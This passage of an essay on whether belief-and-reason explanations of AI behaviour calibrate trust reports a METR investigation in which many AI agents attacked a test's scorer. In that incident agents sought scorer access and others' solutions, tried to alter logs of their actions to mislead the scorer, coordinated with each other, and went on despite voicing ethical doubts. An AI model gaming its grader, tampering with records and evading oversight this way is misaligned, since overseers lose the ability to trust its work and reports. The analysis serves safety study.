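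METR also had an AI model read the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label the reasons they gave. An agent could get more than one label.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
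| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts don't distinguish between the two leading explanations, since nearly every agent gave both reasons. When the AI model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR says the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might have wanted the records for clues about the scorer. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

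The tests with hints are another reason for caution, because they show that chains of thought can leave out what changed the model's answer. An agent's reasoning could mention the scorer but omit other influences, such as a habit of joining in with others that it had acquired in training. So what the agents did when they already had the answers is stronger evidence for the explanation than what they wrote.

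Some of the behaviour is harder to interpret. One agent that coordinated many others hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. It sent agents to check and seemed to lose interest when they found no connection, as we would expect if it was looking for clues. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of time.

Other behaviour is harder to explain in terms of beliefs and desires. Agents tried to alter the record of their actions, which they thought the scorer would read, but they openly discussed cheating in their reasoning and seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read that too. A person with the same belief and aim would probably have worried about both. METR isn't sure why the agents didn't, but suggests that they may have learned to treat their chains of thought as private because OpenAI tries not to train its models on them.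 In Malle's terms, this explanation gives the causal history of the agents' reasons rather than the reasons themselves.

A reader suggested a simpler motive in a reply to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators. The system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and may have communicated and concealed things because that helped. This explains much of what happened, but some agents ran experiments to help others even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Several of these agents had decided that they already had almost no chance of succeeding, which makes the sacrifice less puzzling. The reader's account also explains the behavior in terms of intentions, so the disagreement is about which goal to attribute.

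### What the explanation could predict

The investigators explained the attack after it was over and did not use their explanation to predict anything new, but it does imply predictions that someone could test. If the false belief kept the agents working, agents that learned the scorer checked only the data should submit the data and stop, whereas agents that wanted to break into computer systems for its own sake should carry on. METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

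The explanation is still useful to people who design such tests, because it directs their attention to what agents are likely to believe about the marking and to tasks that nobody can complete honestly. The people who made the test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks were impossible to complete honestly, and many of the agents had been working on one of these. To change how a model behaves in general, developers also need to know what in its training led to the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes this as a separate area of inquiry from the agents' reasoning.

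The agents' stated objections were a poor guide to what they would do. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. People also act against their scruples, but we expect a colleague who says "we shouldn't be doing this" to at least slow down. A supervisor who read such a sentence in an agent's reasoning and trusted the agent to hold back would usually have been wrong.

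One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A reader commenting on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, asked for the agent's name so that people could honour "virtuous agents". But its refusal is weak evidence of how another copy of the same model would act. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. The agent that refused was probably a copy too, and may have differed from the rest only in what it happened to have read and written by then. If a person refused when nearly everyone else joined in, we would treat that as evidence of her character and expect her to refuse again.

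### Fluent reasons and calibrated trust

If familiar explanations are to calibrate trust, they have to differ in some noticeable way between a machine's right answers and its wrong ones. Suppose a language model is right 80 per cent of the time, and gives a convincing reason for 95 per cent of its right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a convincingly explained answer is right is

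(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

The reader began with an 80 per cent chance that the answer was right and has learned almost nothing, though she may feel much more confident. If the model's reasons exposed more of its mistakes, so that only 40 per cent of its wrong answers came with a convincing reason, a convincing reason would raise the chance to 90 per cent. She could also be suspicious of answers with unconvincing reasons, since most of those answers would be wrong.

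The faulty robot's sensor reports helped people because the readings tended to conflict when its advice was wrong. A language model can write an equally fluent reason whether its advice is right or wrong. According to the review *The Embodied Hijack*, people take fluent output as a sign of understanding even where a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks suggests it doesn't understand, and they attribute beliefs and intentions most consistently to systems that use language. People may therefore find it hardest to doubt the machines whose explanations sound most familiar.

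De Graaf and Malle could reply that they wanted a machine to give the reasons it actually acted on, not just reasons that sound human. But a listener can't tell the two apart, which is Páez's worry about robots that are easy to read but not transparent. Language models give more support to Bridewell's demand that researchers say what a "belief" does in their system, because these models show how little we learn from the word alone.

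Language models do have one advantage over a human adviser. A user who suspects that the professor's remark swayed the answer can start a new conversation and ask again without the remark, whereas a colleague would remember it. This is a small version of the researchers' own test, and it doesn't depend on the model being honest or on how it words its reasons. But the user has to guess what might have influenced the answer, and an explanation that omits the influence gives her no reason to look for it.
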